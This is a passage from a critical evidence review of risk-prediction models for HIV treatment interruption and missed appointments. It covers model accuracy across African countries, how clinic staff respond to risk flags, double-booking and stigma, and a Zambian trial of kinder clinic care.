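Some of the 257,685 appointments may not have been false alarms, because the patients may have come after a case manager phoned. We can't distinguish them from patients who would have come anyway, because the table includes no similar patients who weren't flagged. The table would look the same whether the flags prevented interruptions, made no overall difference or caused more. If 10% of high-risk appointments would have led to an interruption without the flags, the programme prevented about 5,500 interruptions, and about 252,000 of the flags were false alarms. If the rate without flags would have been 8.03%, the flags made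 no overall difference. If it would have been 7%, they caused about 2,900 extra interruptions.

Nyagah doesn't say how many high-risk patients received the package. The table is close to a plain test of the model only if few of them did; otherwise it mixes the model's accuracy with the effects of the care. Staff don't always manage to act on a flag. Aidsmap's *Machine learning* (2026) describes a separate pilot in western Kenya in which staff called only 54% of flagged patients.

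### Models in other countries

Researchers have tested most other models only on past records. *Applying machine learning and predictive modeling to retention and viral suppression* (2022) introduced PREDICT, the main South African model. Nigeria has a model for people starting treatment (Ogbechie and colleagues, 2023, *Predicting Treatment Interruption Among People Living With HIV in Nigeria*) and a newer one for people with at least two pharmacy visits (Ijaiya, Troncoso and colleagues, 2025, *Use of machine learning in predicting continuity of HIV treatment*).

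Xie, Hu, Kadota and colleagues studied the records of 295,961 people in Tanzania (*Prevention of adverse HIV treatment outcomes*, 2024). Wei, Shao and colleagues later adapted a large language model to records from the same national programme (*Enhanced language models for predicting and understanding HIV care disengagement*, 2026). Haiti has a model built on the national records of 115,822 people.

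| Model | Outcome | Main inputs | Accuracy | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, PREDICT | More than 28 days late for the next visit | Past lateness, numbers of visits and tests, age | AUC 0.69; positive predictive value 18% | Clinic pilot, no national use |
| Nigeria, Ogbechie and colleagues | New patient more than 28 days late for a refill | Details recorded at enrolment, type of clinic | Sensitivity 81%; positive predictive value 83% | Pilot in 2022 |
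| Nigeria, Ijaiya and colleagues | More than 28 days late for the next refill | Past lateness, time in treatment, location | AUC 0.84; positive predictive value 66% | Past records only |
| Tanzania, Xie and colleagues | Leaving care, high viral load or death | Past disengagement, treatment status, age | AUC 0.65 for leaving care | Past records only |
| Tanzania, Wei and colleagues | Out of care for 28 days or more | Records and written summaries of them | AUC 0.77, or 0.71 in a second region | On a university server in California |
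| Haiti | More than 28 days late for a pick-up, 3 to 12 months ahead | Numbers and dates of pick-ups, visits and tests | AUC 0.90 at 3 months, 0.82 at 12 | Past records; integration planned |

These figures can't be used to rank the models, because the patients and outcomes differ. Positive predictive value also depends on how common interruptions are. In the data that Ijaiya and colleagues used, the interruption rate was 34%, about three times the South African rate. Their model had a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 82%, which means it didn't flag 82% of the cases without an interruption. With the same sensitivity and specificity, its positive predictive value would be about 31% at the South African interruption rate and about 11% at the Kenyan rate, instead of 66%.

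Location may also account for part of this model's AUC of 0.84, because the interruption rate was 42% in Niger State and 17% in Adamawa. That difference between states doesn't help a nurse decide which of two patients in the same waiting room to support. Xie and colleagues found that models built for individual sites did better than one model for all of them.

The highest positive predictive value in the table, 83%, is also the most doubtful. Ogbechie and colleagues used enrolment details such as tuberculosis status, pregnancy and breastfeeding, and entered "missing" as the value for any that were blank. About half of the patients had no tuberculosis status on record, and patients with missing details interrupted treatment more often. Without these three details, the model's sensitivity fell from 81% to 62%. Staff may complete such forms over several visits, so the forms of patients who come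 only once would have blanks. The blanks would then be a result of leaving care, and a nurse couldn't use them as a warning. The model did about as well on 1,107 later patients, but that test also used records from after enrolment, so it doesn't rule out this explanation.

Health workers piloted the model on 25 patients as they enrolled between April and July 2022, and it flagged none of them. Their risk scores ranged from 1.8% to 25.7%, all well below the 50% threshold. We would expect such low scores if blanks in the records had produced many of the earlier high ones, but 25 people are too few to tell. Interruptions had also become much rarer before the pilot began, and *Machine Learning in HIV Care and Antiretroviral Therapy* wrongly credits the model for this fall. The pilot was small because the model covered only people given 30 days of medicine, and by then most new patients were getting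 90 days' worth. Of the 48 people who gave feedback, 36 still called the tool useful.

The newer Tanzanian model, a language model, predicted who would leave care better than a conventional model did. Wei and colleagues turned patients' records into text and used them to train Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. Its AUC was 0.77 in the region that supplied the training data and 0.71 in another, compared with 0.71 and 0.65 for the conventional model and 0.57 in both regions for Llama without the extra training. If clinics flagged the quarter of patients with the highest scores, they would catch 78% of those who left care in the first region and 73% in the second. These percentages are sensitivities, though the paper's discussion treats them as the share of flagged patients who left care. That share, the positive predictive value, could be far lower.

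The Tanzanian model also writes out reasons for its predictions, which could help a nurse decide what to do. HIV physicians in Tanzania reviewed 20 cases. They agreed with the prediction in 13 and found the reasons sensible in 12 of those. They found the reasons unhelpful in the other seven, although the prediction was correct in four of them. The explanations therefore did little in the cases where they might have corrected a physician's mistake.

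Haiti's model has the highest AUC, but it covers only people with at least two medicine pick-ups, two clinic visits and two viral load tests, which leaves out those who have just started treatment. Flagging more patients catches more of those who leave care, but a smaller share of the flagged patients leave. Of the 1% of patients with the highest scores, 77% had left care three months later, but they made up only a tenth of everyone who left. Flagging the top 10% would catch 60% of those who left, but just under half of the flagged patients would leave.

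### How far to trust the accuracy figures

In *Evaluating predictive performance, validity, and applicability of machine learning models*, Kwarah, da-Costa Vroom and colleagues (2025) reviewed 12 models that predict HIV treatment interruption, from nine studies published up to September 2024. The mean AUC was 0.668, which they call acceptable, although anything below 0.7 is poor on the scale they cite. Their search was too early to include the newer Nigerian and Tanzanian models or Haiti's.

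The reviewers rated nine of the 12 models at high risk of bias, mostly because of weak statistical analysis. For ten models, the studies didn't report how much data was missing, which readers would need to know to judge the first Nigerian model. All 12 had been tested on data from the same source as their training data, but few had been tested on data from elsewhere. The review's abstract counts two of these external validations, while its main text counts three. PREDICT is better tested than most because Maskew and colleagues also tried it in a different South African population, where they report almost identical performance.

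The review's table shows no real check of calibration for any of the 12 models. It lists a calibration measure for three of them, but that measure is the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value and doesn't compare predicted risks with observed rates. None of the studies used decision curve analysis, which weighs the interruptions a model catches against its false alarms at different thresholds.

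### What one bad year does to a score

Most of these models rely heavily on past attendance, which predicts interruptions in treatment much better than age and sex do. In South African records from the first six months of treatment, 10% of visits by women over 25 led to an interruption, compared with 16% for girls and young women, the highest rate of any age and sex group. Maskew and colleagues found a much larger difference among young men aged 15 to 25, whose rate was 10% if they came on time and 31% if they had returned after an earlier interruption. A programme that targeted all young men would include many who always come, and would miss older women with a history of interruptions, whose rate was 23%.

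Participants in the two trials had answered questions about their lives, such as their travel time and who lived with them. Adding these answers to the clinic records improved prediction surprisingly little, raising the AUC from 0.603 to 0.614. The trials had just 1,193 participants, so a larger study might find a bigger improvement.

*Prediction of First and Multiple Antiretroviral Therapy Interruptions* (Salami, Koech and colleagues, 2026) describes a research model that also relied on patients' histories, using the records of 621,115 Kenyans. The best predictor of repeated interruptions was the average length of a patient's earlier ones. For first interruptions, it was whether the patient received several months of medicine at a time. Clinics tend to offer this to patients who are already doing well, so the model was partly learning from staff's earlier judgements. Given two patients,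 the model correctly predicted which would interrupt treatment sooner in 81% of comparisons for first interruptions and 89% for repeated ones. But the study excluded people who interrupted treatment and didn't come back, so it can't show how well the model would predict who leaves for good.

Suppose a man misses several visits during a year of working away from home, then finds a job near the clinic and starts coming on time. Esra, Carstens and colleagues (2023), in *Historical visit attendance as predictor of treatment interruption*, followed 191,162 South Africans through their first two years of treatment, and their figures show roughly how his risk would change:

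| Most recent visits | Next visit is an interruption |
|---|---|
| On time | 6.3% |
| First interruption | 13.5% |
| Two interruptions in a row | 23.5% |
| Back on time after an interruption | 11.2% |

When he first comes back on time, his risk of another interruption is nearly twice that of a patient whose recent visits were punctual, but about 89 in 100 patients in his position make their next visit without one. His history is not unusual, since 49% of the patients Esra and colleagues followed had at least one interruption in the two years. The study's categories mostly depend on the last two visits, so after two punctual visits he would count as "on time" again.

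PREDICT uses a longer history. Its inputs include the number of times a patient has been more than 28 days late, which can never go down, and the share of visits at which the patient was more than three days late, which falls slowly. If the man was late for four of his first ten visits, his share is 40%. He needs ten punctual visits to bring it down to 20%, and thirty to reach 10%. Thirty visits take two and a half years at one a month, and seven and a half years at one every three months, so the share falls more slowly for patients who need fewer visits.

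His score may fall sooner, because the model also uses other information, such as his viral load. But nothing in the record shows that he has changed jobs. Another man with the same history who still works far away would get the same score, and the nurse would have to ask each man whether he still needs a different pick-up point.

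## What staff do when a patient is flagged

A nurse who sees "high risk" beside a patient's name can ignore it, phone the patient before the next visit, or offer more time or services. The nurse may also expect less of the patient and make less effort, or the clinic may give the patient worse access to care. HIV programmes have published little about which of these happens. Most of the direct evidence comes from general outpatient clinics, which use similar models to predict who will miss an appointment without warning (a "no-show"). These clinics often worry most about wasted slots, so they count it as a success when a patient cancels in good time, but an HIV patient who cancels may still run out of medicine.

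### What HIV staff say

Kromash, Friedman and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Feasibility of an Electronic Tool for Predicting Retention*, surveyed 32 doctors, case managers, social workers and other HIV staff in Chicago between June and December 2022. When told about a tool that would estimate each patient's chance of lapsing from care, 29 (91%) said they would use it to guide their work. Only 20 (63%) were confident that it would predict accurately, so at least nine of those willing to use it lacked that confidence. Sixteen (50%) thought it would do better than their own judgement or their clinic's current system.

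Two-thirds of the staff surveyed liked the idea of checking scores a week before each visit, so that care coordinators could phone high-risk patients and sort out any problems. Half expected lack of time to make this difficult. Most (78%) wanted to see risk as high, medium or low, and only 16% wanted a percentage. That preference is understandable in a busy clinic, but a label doesn't show how often it will be wrong. For the red group in South Africa, "26%" would make this much clearer than "high".

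The staff also guessed what patients would think of the tool, though nobody asked any patients. Twenty-two of the 32 (69%) expected patients to worry that the tool was biased or discriminatory, and 19 (59%) expected them to worry about privacy. About half of the staff thought the tool would be less biased than they were.

In these answers, staff described what they intended to do with a tool they had only read about. More than half worked at the University of Chicago, where the researchers also worked, and Kromash and colleagues acknowledge that people who liked the idea may have been more likely to respond.

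Staff in the South African province of Mpumalanga had gone further and tried a scorecard version of PREDICT. At the Retain6 Project's workshop, the organisers reported that nearly all of these health workers agreed with the scores. The reason is unclear. The scores may have been accurate, or staff may have deferred to them. The scores may also have matched what staff already knew, since PREDICT relies heavily on past lateness, which a nurse can see in the patient's file. A nurse who always agrees with a score learns nothing from it, so its main use is to prompt a conversation that would not otherwise have happened.

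Staff described better conversations, but the organisers acknowledged that this evidence is anecdotal. One participant's remark that patients were more likely to return to a clinician who had shown care before is also anecdotal. The organisers listed better use of staff time as promising but unproven. The workshop report gives no specific case to support the fear that scores would mark out "bad patients". Two of the difficulties that staff raised were more concrete. Treatment guidelines did not let them tailor care, and they had too few services to offer a patient once they knew what was wrong.

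### When nobody acts on the flag

A hospital trust in England bought a model that predicts which patients will miss appointments from an American supplier and tuned it on local records. Clerical staff were to phone patients before their appointments, starting with those at high risk, and offer help such as transport or an interpreter. In *Mixed-methods evaluation of how a predictive model pilot intervention addresses patient non-attendance*, Laverty, McCawley and colleagues (2025) analysed the call records from 2024 and watched staff at work.

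In the first phase, the nine services phoned between 3% and 39% of the patients they could have phoned. Only one service had figures for each risk band, and its staff called 53% of high-risk patients, about the same share as in the HIV pilot in western Kenya.

The reasons were mundane problems with planning, training and staffing. The business case assumed that staff already made reminder calls and would need no extra resources, but some of those given the job were ward clerks or medical secretaries who rarely phoned patients. Training was an hour-long drop-in session on the software, and staff were unsure whom to call, when, and how many times. One staff member said she hadn't signed up to work in a call centre, and she phoned in sick the next day. Two services gave up within weeks because of staff sickness and a lack of cover. Managers commonly described the calls as "nice to have".

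When staff did call, they rarely used the script. Many calls were only a reminder or a closed question, and some took just 20 seconds, which left no time to find out why a patient might not come. If a patient asked for transport or an interpreter, the caller often didn't know how to arrange it.

Some staff openly avoided phoning patients who didn't speak English as a first language. All three observers also noticed that some staff seemed to skip names on the list that were not obviously British. The supplier had removed sex and ethnicity from the model because of concerns about bias. That couldn't prevent bias in whom staff called, which an audit of the scores alone would not have detected.

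Non-attendance fell significantly in three of the nine services, all of which were also trying other ways to reduce it. In the service with the largest fall, from 10.0% to 7.2%, staff had called 39% of patients. Staff in another service also called 39%, but its rate fell only from 11.5% to 11.1%. Laverty and colleagues assumed that calls would not make attendance worse and tested only for improvement, so their test could not detect harm. In one service, non-attendance rose from 20.4% to 22.2%, and the reported p-value of 1.00 implies that a test for an increase would have found one. The calls may not have caused the rise, since this was a simple before-and-after comparison.

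Some patients said during the calls that they had already tried to cancel by phone or email, but the hospital hadn't processed the request. Without the call, the hospital would have recorded a no-show. Because the model uses appointment history, the hospital's mistake could then have raised the patient's score for the next appointment.

### Phoning the patient

Trials are more encouraging than this pilot. *Predictive model-based interventions to reduce outpatient no-shows* (Oikonomidi, Norman and colleagues) found three randomised trials in which staff phoned patients whom a model had flagged. No-shows were 25% to 51% lower among patients assigned to a call. But two of the trials compared a call with no reminder, so they mostly show that reminders work. In the largest trial, by Shah and colleagues, both groups got the usual reminders, and a trained coordinator also phoned half of the patients.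 *Prediction without intervention* (Flagel, 2026) reports no-show rates of 22.8% with the extra call and 29.2% without it.

Even there, the calls probably did not increase attendance, according to Oikonomidi and colleagues. No-shows fall when more patients attend, but also when more cancel, and a phone call makes cancelling easy. A cancellation still helps a hospital that can offer the slot to someone else. An HIV programme that copied the calls would have to count how many patients collected their medicine rather than how many no-shows it avoided.

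Two later American trials also added calls to ordinary reminders. At MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland that serves many poorer patients, Tarabichi and colleagues selected adults with at least a 15% predicted risk of missing an internal medicine appointment. Between January and September 2022, schedulers phoned some of them, chosen at random, and offered transport or a remote appointment to anyone who mentioned an obstacle (Case Western Reserve University, *Case Western Reserve, MetroHealth researchers use AI to improve access to clinics*, 2023). Flagel reports that 33% of the patients assigned to a call missed their appointments, compared with 36% of the others.

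The calls made a larger difference among Black patients, whose no-show rate was 36% with the calls and 42% without them, and so narrowed a racial gap in attendance. Case Western Reserve University announced a "36% reduction" for Black patients, apparently mistaking the rate for the change. The relative reduction was about 14%. Tarabichi said that automatic reminders rely on internet access that not everyone reliably has, and that minority patients were more likely to pick up the phone.

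The largest call trial, Penn Medicine's *Automated calls added to SMS reminders reduce missed appointments among high-risk patients* (2026), tested automated calls. All 59,994 high-risk patients got text reminders, and a randomly selected group also got an automated call that let them confirm, cancel or reschedule. No-shows fell from 11.3% to 9.6%, and completed appointments also rose, from 75.9% to 77.8%. The rise was largest among Black patients, and no-shows fell most in the quarter of patients with the highest predicted risk. An automated system calls everyone on the list, with no risk that a caller will skip unfamiliar names or lose patience, but it can't arrange a lift for a patient who needs one.

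A trial in Zurich found no effect from phoning high-risk patients before their magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans. McMahon, Kluckert and colleagues (2026), in *From prediction to practice*, identified these patients with a model trained on seven years of MRI appointments. For nine months in 2023, a scheduling coordinator phoned a random share of them three to five working days before their scans. Of the 274 patients assigned to a call, 21.9% missed their scans or cancelled with less than two days' notice, compared with 22.0% of the 460 patients in the control group.

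Among patients who answered the phone, 18.4% missed their scan, compared with 26.7% of those who did not answer. McMahon and colleagues conclude that speaking to patients directly could work, but they also suggest that patients who answer may already be more likely to attend. The trial's figures fit the second explanation better. Because patients were randomly assigned, the control group should have included about the same share of people who would have answered, 577 in every 1,000. If an unanswered call has no effect, the other 423 would have missed about 113 scans. The whole control group missed 220 per 1,000, which leaves 107 among the 577 who would have answered, or 18.5%. That is almost the same as the 18.4% among patients who did answer, so the conversation seems to have made no difference to them.

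This calculation is rough because the numbers are small and patients on days without calls went straight into the control group. The whole trial was also too small to rule out a useful effect. Its result is compatible with a difference of up to about six percentage points in either direction, a range that includes the three-point difference at MetroHealth. The calls were also minimal, with no script and no second attempt if nobody answered.

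The next table compares these trials with one by Percac-Lima and colleagues, in which a patient navigator, a trained worker who helps patients find their way through care, made longer calls. The last column shows how many flagged appointments staff would need to respond to in order to prevent one no-show.

| Trial | Response to the flag | No-shows without it | No-shows with it | Flagged appointments per no-show prevented |
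|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | Call from a trained coordinator | 29.2% | 22.8% | 16 |
| Tarabichi and colleagues | Call from a scheduler, with offers of help | 36% | 33% | About 33 |
| Penn Medicine | Automated call | 11.3% | 9.6% | 59 |
| McMahon and colleagues | One attempted call, no script | 22.0% | 21.9% | No clear effect |
| Percac-Lima and colleagues | One or two calls from a navigator | 13.1% | 7.2% | 17 |

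Making 33 live calls to prevent one no-show may be good value for a hospital, but on average 32 of those calls didn't change whether the patient missed the appointment. A friendly call is little burden to these patients. A call in which the nurse starts by bringing up past missed visits is quite different, and none of these trials tested calls like that.

The trials also don't show whether the model is necessary, because all of them compare flagged patients who got a response with flagged patients who did not. Oikonomidi and colleagues found no trial that compared reminders for flagged patients with reminders for everyone, and Flagel still knew of none in October 2026. A simple rule, such as phoning everyone who missed their last appointment, might work nearly as well as the model. In *What are we missing?*, a critique of British policy on missed appointments, Lindsay, Ellis and colleagues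 (2026) argue that a complex system may be unnecessary if past non-attendance is consistently the best predictor of future non-attendance.

Reported effects can be much larger outside trials. Flagel lists an evaluation from the United Arab Emirates in which no-shows halved after coordinators began contacting high-risk patients. The evaluation had no control group, and four of its eight authors had ties to the vendor. Among the randomised trials in the table, only the navigator trial found an effect close to that size.

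### Offering more time or services

The navigator trial is the best evidence that a fuller response can do more than a reminder. The navigator, who spoke English and Spanish, phoned the highest-risk fifth of cancer patients seven days before their appointments and again the day before. The calls lasted two to ten minutes, long enough to answer questions, explain what the visit involved and deal with obstacles. No-shows fell by 45% and cancellations rose by 16%, though Oikonomidi and colleagues rated the trial at high risk of bias because of how the researchers assigned patients to groups.

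The benefits were clearest among English speakers, and among white and Black patients. The trial found no significant effect for speakers of other languages, for Hispanic or Asian patients, or for people on Medicaid, the American insurance programme for people with low incomes, though these groups may have been too small to show one. The result provides no evidence that longer calls mainly help the people who face the most obstacles. It also differs from the MetroHealth and Penn results, where Black patients gained most.

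None of these trials separates the effect of the services from the effect of the call. MetroHealth's schedulers offered transport only to patients who mentioned a problem, and the published comparison is between patients who were assigned a call and patients who weren't. To learn what transport adds, researchers would have to call every patient and offer transport to a random half. The same problem would arise with Kenya's package of care for high-risk HIV patients.

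Staff seem to know what information they need. In Chicago, 84% wanted the tool to include transport problems, 75% unstable housing and 66% substance use. A single score would not show which of these problems a patient has. Knowing that the problem is transport also doesn't help much if the clinic has no money for bus fares.

Patients may miss appointments partly because of problems at the clinic. When Penn Medicine surveyed 186 patients who had missed appointments, the most common reason, given by 22%, was that they did not know they had one. An extra reminder might fix that, but so might a better booking system, which would also help unflagged patients.

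### Expecting less of the patient

A flag might also lower what staff expect of a patient. A nurse who thinks a patient will drop out anyway may explain less, listen less or give up sooner after an unanswered call. None of the no-show trials measured this, since they recorded attendance and not how staff spoke to patients. The closest evidence is about the wording of medical records.

In an experiment reported in *Do Words Matter?* (Goddu and colleagues, 2018), 413 medical students and doctors in training each read one of two notes about a fictional man with sickle cell disease who had come to hospital in severe pain. Both notes contained the same medical facts, but one used neutral language and the other used phrases that cast doubt on his pain or presented him as a difficult patient. Readers of the stigmatising note had more negative attitudes towards him, with an average score of 20.6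 compared with 25.6 on a scale from 7 to 35, and chose less aggressive treatment for his pain.

Because the experiment used random assignment, it is good evidence that wording in a record can change how a reader judges and treats a patient. It applies only partly to risk scores. The stigmatising note conveyed another clinician's opinion of the man's character, whereas "high risk of interruption" is a forecast of what a patient will do and expresses no contempt. However, readers may treat a note as one colleague's view and a score as objective fact, which could make the score harder to dismiss. Some Retain6 Project participants disliked the word "risk" itself, because it implies that the patient is doing something wrong when the cause is often outside her control. The experiment also measured a single decision about an invented patient whom the reader would never meet, while a nurse in an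 HIV clinic may have known the patient for years.

Behavioural flags look more like risk flags. Hospitals attach them to the records of patients who have threatened or attacked staff, to warn the next person who opens the record. *Prevalence of Behavioral Flags in the Electronic Health Record* (Agarwal et al., 2023) studied these flags in American emergency departments. Few patients had one, but Black patients were more likely to have one than white patients. Among flagged patients, Black patients also waited longer than white patients to see a clinician.

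This can't show that the flags caused the delay, because all the patients compared, Black and white, had flags. Staff add a behavioural flag by hand after an incident, so their prejudices can affect who gets one, and the flag warns them to protect themselves. A retention model, by contrast, applies the same formula to everyone, and its flags are supposed to prompt help. But the formula also relies on records that staff keep, as the unprocessed cancellations in the English pilot show. For HIV care, the evidence on behavioural flags shows at most that one group can be flagged more often than another and that flagged patients can still be treated unequally.

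Researchers could test the effect of risk scores directly and cheaply by giving nurses the same patient record, with a red score added to some copies at random. They could then ask how long the nurses would spend with the patient, what they would offer and how they would explain a late visit. They could also compare a colour with a percentage, or add a line giving the patient's likely obstacle to care. Such a study would still measure only what nurses intend to do.

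### Giving flagged patients worse access

A clinic that expects a patient not to come can give someone else the same slot. This practice, called double-booking or overbooking, causes no problem unless the patient does come, in which case two people arrive for one appointment. Epic's record system, which covers more than 45% of Americans, comes with a model that predicts no-shows, and clinics can use its score to decide whom to phone or whom to double-book. A Medical Xpress (2021) article on discrimination by medical AI mentions Epic's tool.

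A false alarm causes more trouble when staff double-book the appointment than when they phone the patient. If 100 flagged patients would miss appointments at the MetroHealth rate without calls, 36%, then phoning them all gives 64 people a reminder they did not need. If the clinic instead double-books all 100, each with a second patient who has a 10% chance of not coming, both patients would arrive for about 58 of the 100 slots, and the doctor would have to rush them or make one wait. A model that overestimates risk makes this worse, and *External Validation of an EHR-Based Model for Risk of Patient No-Show* found that one model did so among high-risk patients.

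Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, argued against double-booking, or giving two patients the same slot, in *Health Affairs* in 2020. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tools built into EHRs present potential biases to vulnerable patient populations* summarises their argument that the practice can harm patients when both turn up and that the models may be biased against vulnerable groups. People miss appointments because they lack transport, childcare or paid time off, so double-booking would give the most crowded slots to those who already find it hardest to come. Flagel describes a case study by Murray and colleagues of an academic health system that rejected double-booking for these reasons and phoned patients instead. The vendor's model had used ethnicity, religion and financial class among its inputs. After the calls began, no-shows in 12 clinics fell by an average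 of 9% compared with the year before, but there was no control group.

Removing ethnicity from the inputs would not solve the problem, because a score based on past attendance alone can still be correlated with race. Lindsay and colleagues cite work by Samorani and colleagues, who found that double-booking appointments according to patients' predicted risk of missing them gave Black patients a worse experience, because race and missed appointments were so closely correlated.

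The trial evidence on double-booking is weak. Oikonomidi and colleagues found three studies and had very low certainty about any effect on attendance. In one of them, at an American endoscopy clinic, sessions ran about half an hour longer on double-booking days. The researchers offered the extra slots to other patients as a "fast track", with an appointment within two weeks instead of after more than a month, and Black patients were about twice as likely as white patients to accept. Double-booking can therefore help some disadvantaged patients get care sooner, even though it makes sessions more crowded for others. None of the three studies measured patients' experience beyond waiting time.

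When a clinic double-books a flagged patient's slot instead of phoning her, it does best if she stays away. If she comes and waits two hours, she may be less willing to return, and her next missed appointment will look like evidence that the model was right. Nobody has shown that this happens, but it would be the same self-fulfilling pattern as in the thousand-patient example, with a long wait in place of a scolding.

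Some responses restrict access more openly. Lindsay and colleagues reviewed research, interviews and 62 British news and health service items about missed appointments. They found proposals to fine patients or remove them from waiting lists or their family doctor's list, and one research paper called people who miss several appointments "repeat offenders". Punishment is a familiar idea in these discussions, and clinics could easily use risk scores to support it. The news search was informal, so it doesn't show how often clinics punish patients in these ways. Such punishment would also fall on people in poor health. In the records of 550,083 Scottish patients, the 19% who missed two or more appointments with their family doctor in a year had more long-term illness and were more likely to die early.

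In 2024 the US health department issued a rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health care. From May 2025, the rule required clinics and hospitals that take federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, sex, age, disability or similar traits, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. This duty covered tools that support clinical decisions. The department explained in its commentary that the duty did not cover patient scheduling, though the general ban on discrimination still applied. The duty might therefore apply when staff use a model to choose who gets counselling, but would not apply when they use the same model to choose whom to double-book.

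In HIV care, the most likely restriction is a cautious one, in which a nurse may hesitate to give a patient with a red flag several months of medicine at once. If the patient then had to come monthly instead of quarterly, they would have three times as many appointments that they could miss. *Behavioral and Engagement Predictors of Arthroplasty Clinic No-Shows*, a study of a prediction model for joint replacement patients, warns against using scores to restrict scheduling or give patients lower priority, and recommends transport help and flexible appointments instead. If a flagged patient has trouble getting to the clinic, giving them three months of medicine would help more than requiring monthly visits.

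## How treatment in the clinic affects patients' trust

The risk score is on the nurse's screen, so a patient usually learns about it only through what the nurse does. If the 23-year-old woman from the first example arrives three days late and the nurse, who has seen the red flag, asks sharply why she can't keep an appointment, she may decide that he thinks badly of her. The next time she skips some pills, she may tell him that she took them all, and if she misses another visit, she may be too ashamed to come back. If he asks instead what made it hard to come, she may feel that someone at the clinic cares whether she turns up, and the flag may help keep her in treatment.

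Few studies directly examine patients whom an HIV clinic has flagged. Researchers know more about the separate steps, though much more about some than others.

| Step | Best evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| A flag changes how staff treat a patient | An experiment on the wording of medical notes | Weak: it used an invented patient and no risk flag |
| The patient feels judged or cared for | Patients' own accounts and surveys after visits | Good for staff behaviour in general, very little for flags |
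| A patient who feels judged hides problems | Focus groups | Weak: some patients do this, but nobody knows how many |
| Staff behaviour affects whether patients come back | A randomised trial at 24 Zambian clinics | Fairly strong |

### Scolding after a missed visit

For *'We have goals but [it is difficult]'*, Ndirangu, Gichane and colleagues (2022) held eight focus groups in Cape Town with 69 women who had HIV and used alcohol or other drugs. Women said staff shouted at patients who had missed an appointment. One said this makes a person "scared to go back to the clinic", so she ends up stopping treatment. If a woman complained, staff might move her folder so that she was seen last.

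Fear of being scolded also led women to hide missed doses. Staff counted patients' leftover pills to check whether they had taken their medicine, so some women gave away the pills they had skipped. One said, laughing, that they all did it. A nurse who sees a perfect pill count has no reason to ask what is going wrong.

These accounts show that scolding can keep patients away, but not how often it does. The women averaged 13 drinks a day and may have met more disapproval than other patients. They gave many other reasons for missing treatment, including hunger, bus fares, violence on the way to the clinic and fear that neighbours or family would find out they had HIV. All had completed two workshops and agreed to come back for a group discussion, so the discussions probably missed women who had cut off contact.

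Being scolded by staff may also keep a patient away longer, even if she first left for another reason. *Effect of a person-centered care intervention on return and sustained reengagement* (Mody, Sikombe and colleagues, 2026) draws on Norma Ware's theory of disengagement. A patient may first miss a visit because of a funeral or a job in another town. If staff have treated her badly before, she may then feel guilty or afraid and put off returning. If they are unfriendly when she does return, she is more likely to leave again.

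Patients say that kindness matters a great deal to them. Sikombe, Mody and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of a multicomponent, person-centred care intervention on client experience*, cite an earlier Zambian study in which people who had dropped out of care chose between hypothetical clinics. Their choices implied that they would travel 40 km farther, or wait more than ten hours, to see a kind provider. They didn't actually have to make the trip, so the distance they would really travel is probably much shorter.

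Evidence from South Africa suggests that staff behaviour is only part of the problem. About a quarter of adults who start ART there do not stay continuously in care for the first six months, according to Maskew, Mutanda and colleagues (2025) in *Drivers of disengagement from care during the first six months*. Stigma was a common theme among patients who struggled to stay, and the researchers suggest that more welcoming staff might help. But few characteristics predicted who would leave, and of those that did, hunger and long waiting times looked the easiest to change.

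### The Zambian trial

The best test of whether staff behaviour affects retention took place at 24 public HIV clinics in Zambia's Lusaka province between August 2019 and November 2021. It was a stepped-wedge trial, in which every clinic eventually gets the intervention but the clinics start in a random order. A new group of clinics was due to start every six months, but COVID-19 extended one step to nine months.

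Nurses ran a two-day course on communication, empathy, teamwork and coping with stress for 2,567 clinic staff, including security guards and cleaners. Coaches then visited each clinic about three times a month to help staff put the course into practice. The researchers surveyed patients as they left the clinic and gave staff the results every quarter. Twice a year, clinics with the best or most improved ratings could earn up to $75.

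The table combines the main results from Sikombe and colleagues with the later analysis by Mody and colleagues. Unlike the plain percentages, the adjusted effects account for differences between clinics and changes over time.

| Outcome | Usual care | With the programme | Adjusted effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits that patients rated as poor | 23.3% | 3.5% after six months | 16.9 points lower |
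| Appointments missed by more than 30 days | 25.3% | 22.0% | 4.2 points lower |
| In care at 15 months | 80.2% | 83.6% | 5.9 points higher |
| Returned within a year of an interruption | 67.7% | 72.3% | Rate of return 1.16 times as high |
| Interrupted again within a year of returning | 55.6% | 44.3% | Rate of interruption halved |
| In care a year after an interruption | 51.5% | 60.1% | 1.19 times as likely |

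Politeness alone is unlikely to explain the fall in poor ratings. The ratings came from patients whom the researchers had taught to judge a visit. Staff didn't know which patients these were, and the patients didn't know whether their clinic had started the programme.

To analyse returns, Mody and colleagues followed 128,910 people who were more than 30 days late for a visit. They grouped these people by whether the programme had begun at their clinic by their last visit before the absence. Absent patients can't see how staff are treating patients now, so the higher rate of return suggests that they remember how staff treated them. Trained staff may also have been friendlier when they phoned absent patients, and the trial can't separate the two explanations.

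The programme seems to have done more to keep people in care after they returned than to bring them back. Of every 1,000 people who interrupted treatment under usual care, 677 returned within a year and 515 were in care at the end of it, which is 76% of the number who returned. Under the programme, 723 returned and 601 were in care at the end of the year. If the proportion who stayed had still been 76%, about 550 would have been in care. By this rough calculation, about 35 of the 86 extra people were in care because more people returned, and about 51 because those who returned were more likely to stay.

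These results call for caution because Mody and colleagues planned their analysis only after seeing the trial's main results and tested several outcomes, which makes a chance finding more likely. They also had to leave out more than half of the 128,910 people when estimating the adjusted effect on being in care a year later, because those people's clinics had switched to the programme or the study had ended too soon. When they compared only the first eight clinics to start with the last eight, the effects were of similar size, but those on return and repeat interruption were no longer statistically significant. That comparison is much less precise, so it neither confirms the result nor casts much doubt on it.

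The records were also incomplete. About 73% of everyone who visited the clinics counted as having had an interruption during the 27 months, which is a strikingly high share. Some of these people may never have been late, because some appointment dates were missing, especially during the pandemic, and the researchers filled them in using the clinic's average interval. The results barely changed when the researchers left out everyone with a filled-in date. Some patients who seemed to have left may have moved to another clinic.

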